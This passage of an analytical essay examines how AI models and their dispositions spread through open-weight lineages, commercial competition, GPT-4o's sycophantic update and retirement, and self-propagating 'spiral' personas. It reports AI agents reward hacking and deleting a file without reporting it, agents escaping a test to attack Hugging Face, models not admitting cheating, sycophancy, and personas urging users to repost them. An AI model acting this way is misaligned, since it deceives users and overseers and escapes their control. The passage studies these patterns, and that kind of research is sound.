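Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing their metadata, such as licence, language and task, and gave more weight to rare terms. Members of a family resembled one another far more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

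Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. Suppose a parent has ten traits, and each child has a 20% chance of changing each trait to something new. On average, a child then shares eight traits with its parent, and two children share about 6.4 with each other. If every child instead changes the same two traits in the same way, each still shares eight with the parent, but the children share all ten. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes on Hugging Face are fast and tend to go in a consistent direction.

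Licences change in 15% of cases, mostly from restrictive or commercial ones, such as Google's Gemma licence, to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. At that rate, about half of lines would still have their original licence after four generations. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that the demand for openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Descendants tend to list fewer languages than their base models and drift towards English. Their documentation shrinks to about half the length of the parent's, and about 30% of descendants have pages worded as automatically generated.

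These trends compare children with their parents, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation and aren't evidence of selection. Selection would mean that models with permissive licences had more descendants or downloads than others, and it could work in the opposite direction to these trends. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, licences that allow any use lost share of downloads, mainly to licences with rules on acceptable use.

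The traits are also just labels on the models' pages, and two models with identical labels may refuse different requests. Sibling models may have similar labels partly because the same software filled in their pages. The study shows that related models tend to have similar labels, but it didn't compare the models' weights or behaviour, so it can't show whether they also have similar values.

### Which families are growing

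In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading open language models. Each month they counted new fine-tuned models and adapters, leaving out copies that people had merely repackaged to run on their own computers. By this count, three families have led in turn.

| Family | Earlier share of new descendants | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (from the French company of that name) | 57% in December 2023 | 4% or less |
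| Llama (Meta) | 44% in August 2024 | 11% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1% in January 2024 | 69% |

More than two thirds of the new descendants came from one family, even though thousands of uploaders made these choices independently. Boudry had expected such independence to keep AIs diverse.

Downloads have shifted similarly. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen passed Llama in September 2025 and had 942 million downloads by March 2026, against Llama's 476 million. DeepSeek and Mistral had about 128 million and 124 million in January. According to theCUBE Research, Hugging Face's own figures for the first seven months of 2026 give Qwen about 2 billion downloads, roughly 55 times the total for Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Google had 418 million and Meta 227 million, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Alibaba claims more than 3 billion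 for Qwen over six months.

Meta's share of downloads fell mostly because other families grew. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an analysis by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, credits each download to the base model at the root of its family. Monthly downloads of Meta's family fell from 50.7 million to 40.8 million in the year to September 2026, while the total for all families rose 2.8-fold. These figures imply that Meta's share fell from about 16% to 4.6%. Even if its downloads had stayed at 50.7 million, its share would have dropped to about 5.7%. Qwen's share rose from 29% to 51% over the same year.

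Qwen's growth law is less clear. Rai describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which more users build more descendants, which attract more users. But Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives a roughly constant 180 to 210 new Qwen descendants a day from January to July. The total grew by more than a third in those months, to 151,448, so a strong cycle should have raised the daily number. A constant daily increase fits better, and under that law a rival that also gains descendants at a steady rate keeps a lasting share. Seven months is a short period, though, and Qwen's monthly downloads rose by about three quarters between December and February, when Alibaba released a new series.

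### What a download measures

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated software test that fetches a small model 1,000 times a day would add 30,000 downloads a month, while a company that fetches a large model once and serves a million people with it would add one. Companies may also store their own copies or use another repository, so the count leaves out much real use.

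Small models gain most from download counts. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six rival organisations combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. Interconnects, the publication behind *The ATOM Report*, found spikes of more than 10 million downloads for a single small Qwen model. Rankings also depend on which models are included. OpenAI came first in one US government count because it included GPT-2, a model from 2019.

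The account name on a model's page can also mislead readers about who developed the model. The Stochastic Parrot reports that in September 2026, 38% of the Qwen family's downloads were of copies uploaded by other accounts, compared with 70% for Mistral and 8% for OpenAI. Crediting each download to the uploader would therefore understate Mistral's downloads far more than OpenAI's.

Shares of use can differ considerably from shares of downloads. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. Lambert and Brand report that, among the ten most used open models there in January 2026, DeepSeek's handled 31% of the text and Xiaomi's handled 27%. Xiaomi's model was about a month old and did not have a comparable share of downloads.

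Age doesn't necessarily reduce downloads. None of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026, up to August, was published that year. One small model that turns text into numbers for search is several years old and had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. But engagement with a new model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face (2026). An old model can keep a large share of downloads if working software depends on it, while most others stay in the repository unused.

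### Variants that refuse less

A disposition to refuse certain requests counts as a value here because it shows in what a model does. Some people alter open-weight models to refuse less and publish the altered versions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports 3,471 such variants on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. About 89 new variants appeared each month until late 2025, when automation made them easier to produce. After that, about 338 appeared each month.

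*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a separate study, counted 11,598 variants among more than 700,000 language models, or about 1.7%. The number created each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Uploads of all kinds were also increasing, so this rise alone doesn't show that the variants gained share. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few popular models can dominate such an average, and one had more than 2.5 million.

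The variants come largely from whichever base models are popular. In 10a Labs' collection, 57% descend from Western models, mainly Llama, and 38% from Chinese models, mainly Qwen. The share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide use rather than a preference for Chinese models.

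Convenience also seems to drive uptake. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend these variants, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Thirty percent of the applications run on one family of variants, mainly because it is easy to install. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began when the variants became easier to install, months before the number of new variants jumped.

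Models sometimes disappear from this population. One account that had published 936 of the compressed copies, about 11% of the total, has since vanished from Hugging Face with all its models. Copies in other accounts and repositories can keep the same variants available.

### Whether a value has caused faster copying

The account that vanished is the clearest case of someone copying models because of a disposition. Whoever ran it chose models whose names or descriptions advertised reduced refusals. Another large account seems to have no such preference, since only 6% of the more than 26,000 models it has converted are variants of this kind. A disposition, or at least a label advertising one, can therefore attract copying, but this doesn't show that these variants multiply faster than other models overall.

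The variants that refuse less have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, provides a rough comparison with ordinary models. It lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to one common compressed format. If the total of 151,448 Qwen descendants includes these, there is about one conversion for every four other descendants. By that measure, people repackage the variants that refuse less about ten times as often. But the Qwen figure covers only one format, and the other descendants include adapters and abandoned experiments that few people would repackage. The gap could be much smaller between models of similar quality.

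The evidence favours causes other than values for why some model families are copied more than others. Download counts and family trees don't record how often Qwen and Llama models refuse requests, what political answers they give or how honest they are. Even if the families differ greatly in these respects, they also differ in other ways that affect copying. theCUBE Research credits Qwen's lead to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and permissive licences. Lambert and Brand add that a small lead in capability can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best model available. The weights are free to download, so price affects adoption mainly through the cost of running the models, which depends on their size.

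*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares models of similar size on a public leaderboard, which comes closer to a fair test.

| Size of model | Llama's descendants | Qwen's descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 55 | 207 |
| 7 to 8 billion weights | 287 | 33 |

If developers chose between the families for their values, and each family had the same values at every size, the same family should have won both comparisons. A different family won each, which suggests that something specific to each model mattered more, though two pairs are too few to establish this.

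To isolate the effect of a value, researchers could fine-tune one base model into two versions that differ only in one disposition, publish both under the same licence and in the same formats, and count the descendants of each a year later. They would need to run the experiment both with and without a description of the disposition, since people may choose a model for its label before seeing how it behaves.

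The variants that refuse less come close to a natural version of this experiment, because they have the same size and running cost as their parents and may have similar abilities. It would be fairer to compare them with versions of the same parent that other volunteers fine-tuned and published at about the same time than with the parent itself. One Llama model with 8 billion weights has had 152 million downloads, about 10,000 times the average for these variants, but some of that difference may be due to Meta's name.

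## Competition for customers among commercial models

Anyone can copy an open-weight model from Hugging Face, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and sell access to the models. Each company runs as many copies as its customers' requests require. A commercial model's share of use therefore depends on which models users and purchasing departments choose and how software routes requests, and the model's values may not be a factor in any given case.

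### How customers move between models

Home users can switch chatbots in a minute. According to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), which reports figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, they choose mainly by trust in the brand and by basic features. Gemini attracts people who already use Google's services, and Claude has become a convenient tool for work. About 17% of ChatGPT's active users see advertisements, which annoy some of them. Advertising is OpenAI's decision and is weak evidence of how its models behave.

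Default placement attracts users who never compare assistants. Google can put Gemini in front of people who use Android phones, Gmail and Search, and International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) lists this as one of Gemini's advantages.

A small number of corporate customers control large amounts of model use. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A customer of that size can afford to test how a model behaves before signing a contract, but few individuals would test a model before buying access.

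Price matters most to customers whose software sends millions of requests. Some of them use a router, a program that picks a model for each request, perhaps a cheap one for easy questions and an expensive one for hard ones. The router's rule determines which values gain share. If the router maximizes passed tests per dollar, a model that cheats on the tests undetected will get more work, much as the cheating coder did in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

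### Users, sessions and revenue

The table gives the main counts of users and visits for 2026, from International Business Times and Monavista Daily.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own latest count | 1.2 billion a week | over 1 billion a month | — |
| Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users, May | 1.1 billion | 662 million | 245 million |
| Share of the assistant market, May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
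| Share of web visits to chatbots, autumn | — | about 25% | 11.7% |

The companies' own user counts aren't comparable, because a monthly count includes people who came only once that month. Sensor Tower estimated each service's users for the same month, so its figures can be compared. Dividing each service's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion every time, so that total seems to count a person who uses three assistants three times.

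In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT's market share had fallen below half for the first time. ChatGPT still gained roughly 300 million weekly users in 2026, more than any rival, but its share fell because other services grew faster.

ChatGPT's lead is much larger when measured by sessions. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives it 61 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions on six chatbots in September, or about 50 sessions for each of its weekly users. The months and the list of services differ from Sensor Tower's, but much of the difference in ChatGPT's lead is probably because its users return more often.

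Anthropic leads OpenAI in revenue, though not in users. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was about $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was $50 billion, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The two companies count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records all $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own part of certain sales. Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion, and Anthropic would have 54% of the two companies' combined revenue, although Claude had only 18% of the two services' combined users in May.

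Growth within one company is easier to compare because its accounting stays the same. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion to $65 billion, so OpenAI's must have risen from about $21 billion to $40 billion. OpenAI's revenue nearly doubled, but its share of the combined total fell from 70% to 38%.

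Token counts would measure how much work the models do better than any of these, since a coding agent may write for hours in response to one request. But models split text into tokens differently, so even complete counts would need adjusting. For now, a value found only in Claude could be rare in people's conversations but common in paid office work.

### Cheating rates and market share

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave in its tests. One test uses 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had been told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and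 Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

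The margins of error are wide because there are so few scenarios. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but they are clearly separated from the worst.

Market share doesn't follow these rates in any simple way. Claude cheats fairly little and grew fastest in percentage terms, while Grok cheats a lot and stalled in 2026, which fits the idea that customers reward honest agents. But OpenAI's models cheat least and ChatGPT's share of users fell, while Gemini gained share during a period when one of Google's models cheated in most runs. Four companies are too few to show whether customers reward honesty. Gray Swan's reports on GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 are also from November, and those models came out after the spring, so their conduct can't have attracted customers who signed up then.

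Besides cheating, Gray Swan has benchmarks for flattery, manipulative design and, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), ideological bias. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for flattery and 30.7% for manipulative design, where lower is presumably better. Google's newest models were among the best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, which is more a matter of security than of values. A customer choosing a model for its conduct would still have to decide which kinds of conduct matter.

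Share can also shift between one company's models, and counting the company's users will not reveal it. Suppose a service that uses Gemini 4 Neon for everything starts routing 80% of its requests to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The service would have the same customers and supplier, but if Gray Swan's rates held in ordinary use, cheating would rise from 8.0% of tasks to 16.5%.

### When a new model inherits the customers

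A company that wins customers with one model usually moves them to its next model, which has been trained differently. So the transmission term of the Price equation can be much larger than the selection term.

This example uses Gray Swan's real cheating rates, but the shares and growth factors are invented. Two services, one running Claude Opus 5 and the other Gemini 3.8 Flash, each start with half of the use. After a year, the first has moved all its customers to Claude Opus 5.5 and the second has moved all its customers to Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

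| | Starting share (invented) | Growth factor (invented) | Share after a year | Old model's cheating rate | New model's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude service | 50% | 1.5 | 55.6% | 14.1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini service | 50% | 1.2 | 44.4% | 62.8% | 18.6% |

The average cheating rate starts at 38.5%. The selection term is −2.7 percentage points, because the service that cheats less grew faster. The transmission term is 0.556 × (4.1 − 14.1) + 0.444 × (18.6 − 62.8), or −25.2 points. The average ends at 10.5%, and retraining accounts for nine tenths of the fall.

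If the growth factors were reversed, selection would raise the average by 2.7 points, but retraining would still bring it down to 12.2%. Selection between the two old models could not have brought it below 14.1%, even if every customer had left the worse one.

If the old models were kept in service and half of each service's customers stayed with the model they had, the average would fall only to 23.1%. Keeping the old models would protect customers just as well against a new model that was worse.

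Estimating how strongly customers' choices select for particular values would require data that companies don't usually publish, especially the monthly use of each model, in tasks or tokens, rather than totals for a whole app. Researchers would also have to run the same test of values on every model in use, including those due for retirement, and find out where customers went when a model was withdrawn. Tests run without customers' own system prompts may mislead, because those prompts change how a model behaves. To show that a value caused a model's use to grow, researchers would also have to control for price, ability and default placement, which probably explain most of the growth.

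Successive models don't always differ as much as those in the example. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. With about 475 runs per model, differences of that size could be due to chance. But Forkast reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. These are different tests, so the size of the change is unknown, but a shared product name does not guarantee that a model has kept its predecessor's disposition.

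### How revenue can carry a value forward

Even when a company builds its next model from scratch, the current model's values can carry over unless the company ignores what sold, and most companies have reasons not to ignore it. If customers renew their contracts because an agent reports its failures, the company can make honest reporting a target for the next model and train it on the conversations that customers liked.

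How long an advantage lasts depends on how much of it carries over to each new generation of models. Suppose one company's model cheats 10 points less than its rival's, and this wins it an extra 20% of the market, which lowers average cheating across the market by 2 points. If each new generation keeps half of that difference, 1.25 points remain after three generations, and the extra market share then lowers the average by only 0.25 points. The company can keep the whole difference if it deliberately trains for it.

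Revenue also pays for compute, so a successful company has more compute to train and run its next model. Anthropic has agreed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure behind it. About $71 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is almost nine tenths of the company's annualized revenue. The total covers serving customers as well as training, so it doesn't show how much is spent on new models. A company that spends its revenue this way resembles the saver in the earlier example, except that people at the company decide what to train with the new compute.

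If honest agents sell well, competing companies may all train for honesty, which would improve average conduct in the market without changing any company's share. A study that looked only at whether honest models gained customers would find no effect, even though customer demand had caused the improvement.

### Models trained to win an audience

Customers may also reward convincing falsehoods. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. The models were instructed to stay truthful as they wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles.

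For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each gave their thoughts and chose one message. El and Zou then trained the model only on the message that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table shows the results with text feedback.

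| Setting and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
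| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama, as did encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts. El and Zou count populism as a form of misalignment, which is debatable, since a populist statement need not be false. Of the ten combinations of model and problem, only disinformation in Llama's social media posts became less common, and Llama still won more readers.

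The study's best-known figures make the link between competitive gains and deception look closer than it is. Its summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. The social media figures come from the same model and training method, and the 188.6% rise in disinformation there means about three more false posts in every hundred.

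False claims can't explain most of the extra sales either, unless GPT-4o, which checked the pitches, missed many of them. It flagged false claims in 2.6% of Llama's pitches after training. Even if every flagged pitch won only because of its false claim, that would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point rise in win rate. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 18 of 20 sales pitches, a small sample. Most of the gain must have come from better or more appealing writing, and some deception increased with it because the two were correlated.

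El and Zou tested the sales result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training worked on real readers, but it doesn't show that they preferred the deceptive descriptions. How much deception comes with success also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, and the models again won more contests. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but disinformation in elections didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%.

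In terms of the Price equation, this is a study of transmission. The models changed because the audience's choices determined what they learned, not because the winning model got more copies or customers. The study is therefore a fair small-scale picture of a company that trains its next model on whatever sold. However, large commercial models go through much more safety training than these did. El and Zou also found that OpenAI's service blocked them from training a model on election material, though it had no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

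### Whether buyers reward reliable models

The simulated customers chose once and never found out whether a pitch was true. El and Zou note that real users have other sources of information and may punish sellers for invented claims. A business that depends on renewals can lose more from deception than it gains. Suppose an honest seller wins 50 of every 100 customers and 80% of them stay each month, for an average of five months. A deceptive seller who wins 56 will earn less in total if fewer than about 78% of them stay each month.

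Buyers seem to notice how models behave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody has verified the events they describe. About 43% concern agents that did more than the user had asked, 17% concern destructive actions and only 6% concern reward hacking. Gray Swan presents its tracker partly as a way for businesses to judge the risk of adopting a model, which suggests that it expects some businesses to care how models behave. Cheating was also far less common in Google's and Anthropic's newest models than in some earlier ones. We would expect this if customers had complained, but fear of regulators or engineers' pride in their work could have had the same effect.

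None of this shows that reliable models win customers because they are reliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement within days. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users the next month. Users may have seen no reason to leave, since the agents were part of a test and not the product they used. Many people also kept using GPT-4o when it was flattering them, though the flattery may have been why some of them stayed.

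Like breeders, buyers can select only for what they observe. A customer will drop an agent that deletes their files, but may go for years without noticing that an agent faked a passing test, and so keep the contract. Asking the agent may not reveal the cheating. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

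## GPT-4o, a model its users wanted kept

Unlike a faked test, a model's warm or flattering manner is visible to customers in every conversation, and they may come back for it. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o campaigned for more than a year to keep the model, largely because of how it talked to them. OpenAI at first agreed to keep it but later retired it.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the first year, so the name "GPT-4o" refers to a series of models with somewhat different dispositions.

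The update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

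Users' approval also helped the update pass its final review. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update to everyone. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

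The thumbs-up signal belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, because it changed what the new version learned. The trial was selection between two versions, and the winner received all the traffic. OpenAI published no figures for either effect. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, says that testers came back more often, but OpenAI reported only that they liked the model.

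### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users flooded a Reddit question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with requests to bring it back. The Chinese technology site 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that Altman agreed to let paying users choose it again and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. GPT-4o returned within days. In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

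OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Access then ended in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI ended | Who could still use a GPT-4o model |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | Ordinary use in ChatGPT | Some organisations, and software developers |
| 17 February 2026 | Developers' access to the version last used in ChatGPT | Some organisations, and developers using versions from 2024 |
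| 3 April 2026 | Organisations' use in customised chatbots | Developers using versions from 2024 |
| 23 October 2026 | The first version, from May 2024 | Developers using two later versions from 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | The last two general-purpose text versions | Perhaps developers who pay for dedicated capacity |

The April date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the January date from a list of retirements that OpenAI keeps for developers. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reported the October shutdown of older models. The 2024 versions are poor substitutes for the one people missed. Wu found that OpenAI never gave developers a permanent copy of the later GPT-4o, and the newest copy it provided dates from November 2024.

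Users have continued to campaign, with smaller demands. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices in February. In July a coalition asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded. By 11 October 2026, a petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures, and one to release its weights for research had 472.

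### Whether people prefer flattery

Experiments can separate the appeal of flattery from that of GPT-4o's other qualities, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined being one of the people in it, and saw an AI response that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o whose system prompt instructed it to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

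| Rating of the model that took the user's side, compared with the other | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in its competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morality | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The second experiment exaggerates the appeal of flattery because it compared the flattering model with one instructed to disapprove. Some participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. They also only said whether they intended to come back, and nobody checked whether they did. But they described the flattering model as objective about as often as the critical one, so customers who want honest advice may choose flattery without realising it.

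*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those in the AI groups talked to an assigned model every other day. People with the flattering model felt better understood than people with the neutral one, and the difference grew over time. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70.

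In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, unlabeled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the flattering model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model tended to say its advice was the most objective.

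The effect of this preference on the mix of values depends on who chooses the model. If all 500 people kept the model they picked, the flattering model's share would stay at 54.6%, since the other people want something else. But if a company gave everyone the most popular of the three models, the flattering model's share would be 100%. In OpenAI's April 2025 trial, the company chose for everyone, so a modest preference among testers could decide what every user received.

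*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who discussed ChatGPT's sycophancy online could no longer trust its praise, while others valued the support. None of these studies measured how long customers stay, and even a small effect would matter. If an honest model and a flattering one started with the same number of users, and the honest one kept 95% of them each month while the flattering one kept 96%, the flattering one would have about 29% more of them left after two years. An experiment with a few hundred people in each group would probably miss a difference of one percentage point.

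### Personas that users pass on

Some users also copied personas, the characters a model takes on in conversation. Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a family of personas that claim to have awakened and write at length about spirals and recursion. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in a new chat. A "spore" is a fuller record of one particular persona, which lets a user continue it in another chat or on another company's model. Users posted seeds and spores on Reddit and elsewhere, often at the persona's suggestion. This copied text and did not change the models' weights.

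A seed that includes a request to repost it will, other things being equal, be copied more than one that doesn't. *Persona Parasitology* (2026) therefore argues that selection acts on the text pattern, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could express sincere goodwill while the text behind it spread in ways that harmed its users. Borrowing from the study of parasites, the essay predicts that a persona in a long private relationship will tend to be less harmful to the user than one that needs the user only to post a manifesto, because the relationship depends on the user being able to keep functioning.

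But similar personas need not be copies of one another. These resemble one another because the same model produced them. Lopez found that GPT-4o was almost the only model to produce them unprompted, and that in most cases the main themes seemed to have arisen independently. Some users were upset to find insights they had thought were their own in other people's posts.

The distinction affects what happens when the model goes away. Suppose GPT-4o starts 100 cases a week unprompted, and each case leads to half a new case the following week through reposted text. The total settles at 200 new cases a week. Once GPT-4o is gone, that number halves every week. If each case led to more than one new case, the personas would keep spreading without GPT-4o.

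The timing fits the first possibility better. Lopez saw almost no such cases before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. Lopez also saw a decline from August, when GPT-5 became the default. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, the person who had tracked the original cases reported that only about half were still active in December. A moderator of one Reddit forum estimated that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. But tired users or stricter moderators could also have caused the decline.

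All of this evidence is weak. Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Lopez did not sample accounts at random or use a comparison group. The search missed people who never posted, and few of those who did post shared whole conversations, so it is hard to tell how much of a persona came from its user. Commenters also challenged Lopez's judgement that most cases were harmful. The moderator's estimate was an impression rather than a count. *Persona Parasitology* predicted that distinct variants would appear by late 2026 if selection were strong, but checking this would require a systematic record of the texts over time.

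The text could also get back into model weights through training. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to reach the training data of future models. In an example from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on a "bliss" persona and gave it an everyday opening phrase to continue. The model produced a text about spirals with a "seed" and a request that readers share it. A developer that trained on such posts without filtering them might pass the disposition to a new model, even if no user pasted a seed into it.

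### Retiring a model and deleting it

OpenAI defines a model as shut down when it no longer accepts requests through the standard service for developers. The definition doesn't cover what happens to the weights. Caswell reports that retired models are almost never completely deleted, and that some keep running behind the scenes after they disappear from an app (*Where do old AI models go when they die?*, 2026). GPT-4o's weights may well still exist, but OpenAI has made no public promise to keep them. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers fine-tuned from it, whereas descendants of an open-weight model can continue to exist after its developer loses interest in it.

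Anthropic made such a promise in November 2025, when it committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly or used widely inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences the model expresses about future models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still lets paying customers use it. It also gave the model a blog, after its interview answers included a wish to keep writing.

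People can still talk to Opus 3, so it keeps a small share of use, unlike a model that is only in storage. A promise to keep a model also has to specify which version. If OpenAI stored only the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, it would still have a model called GPT-4o, but not one with the manner that the campaigners miss.

### How much the disposition affected GPT-4o's share

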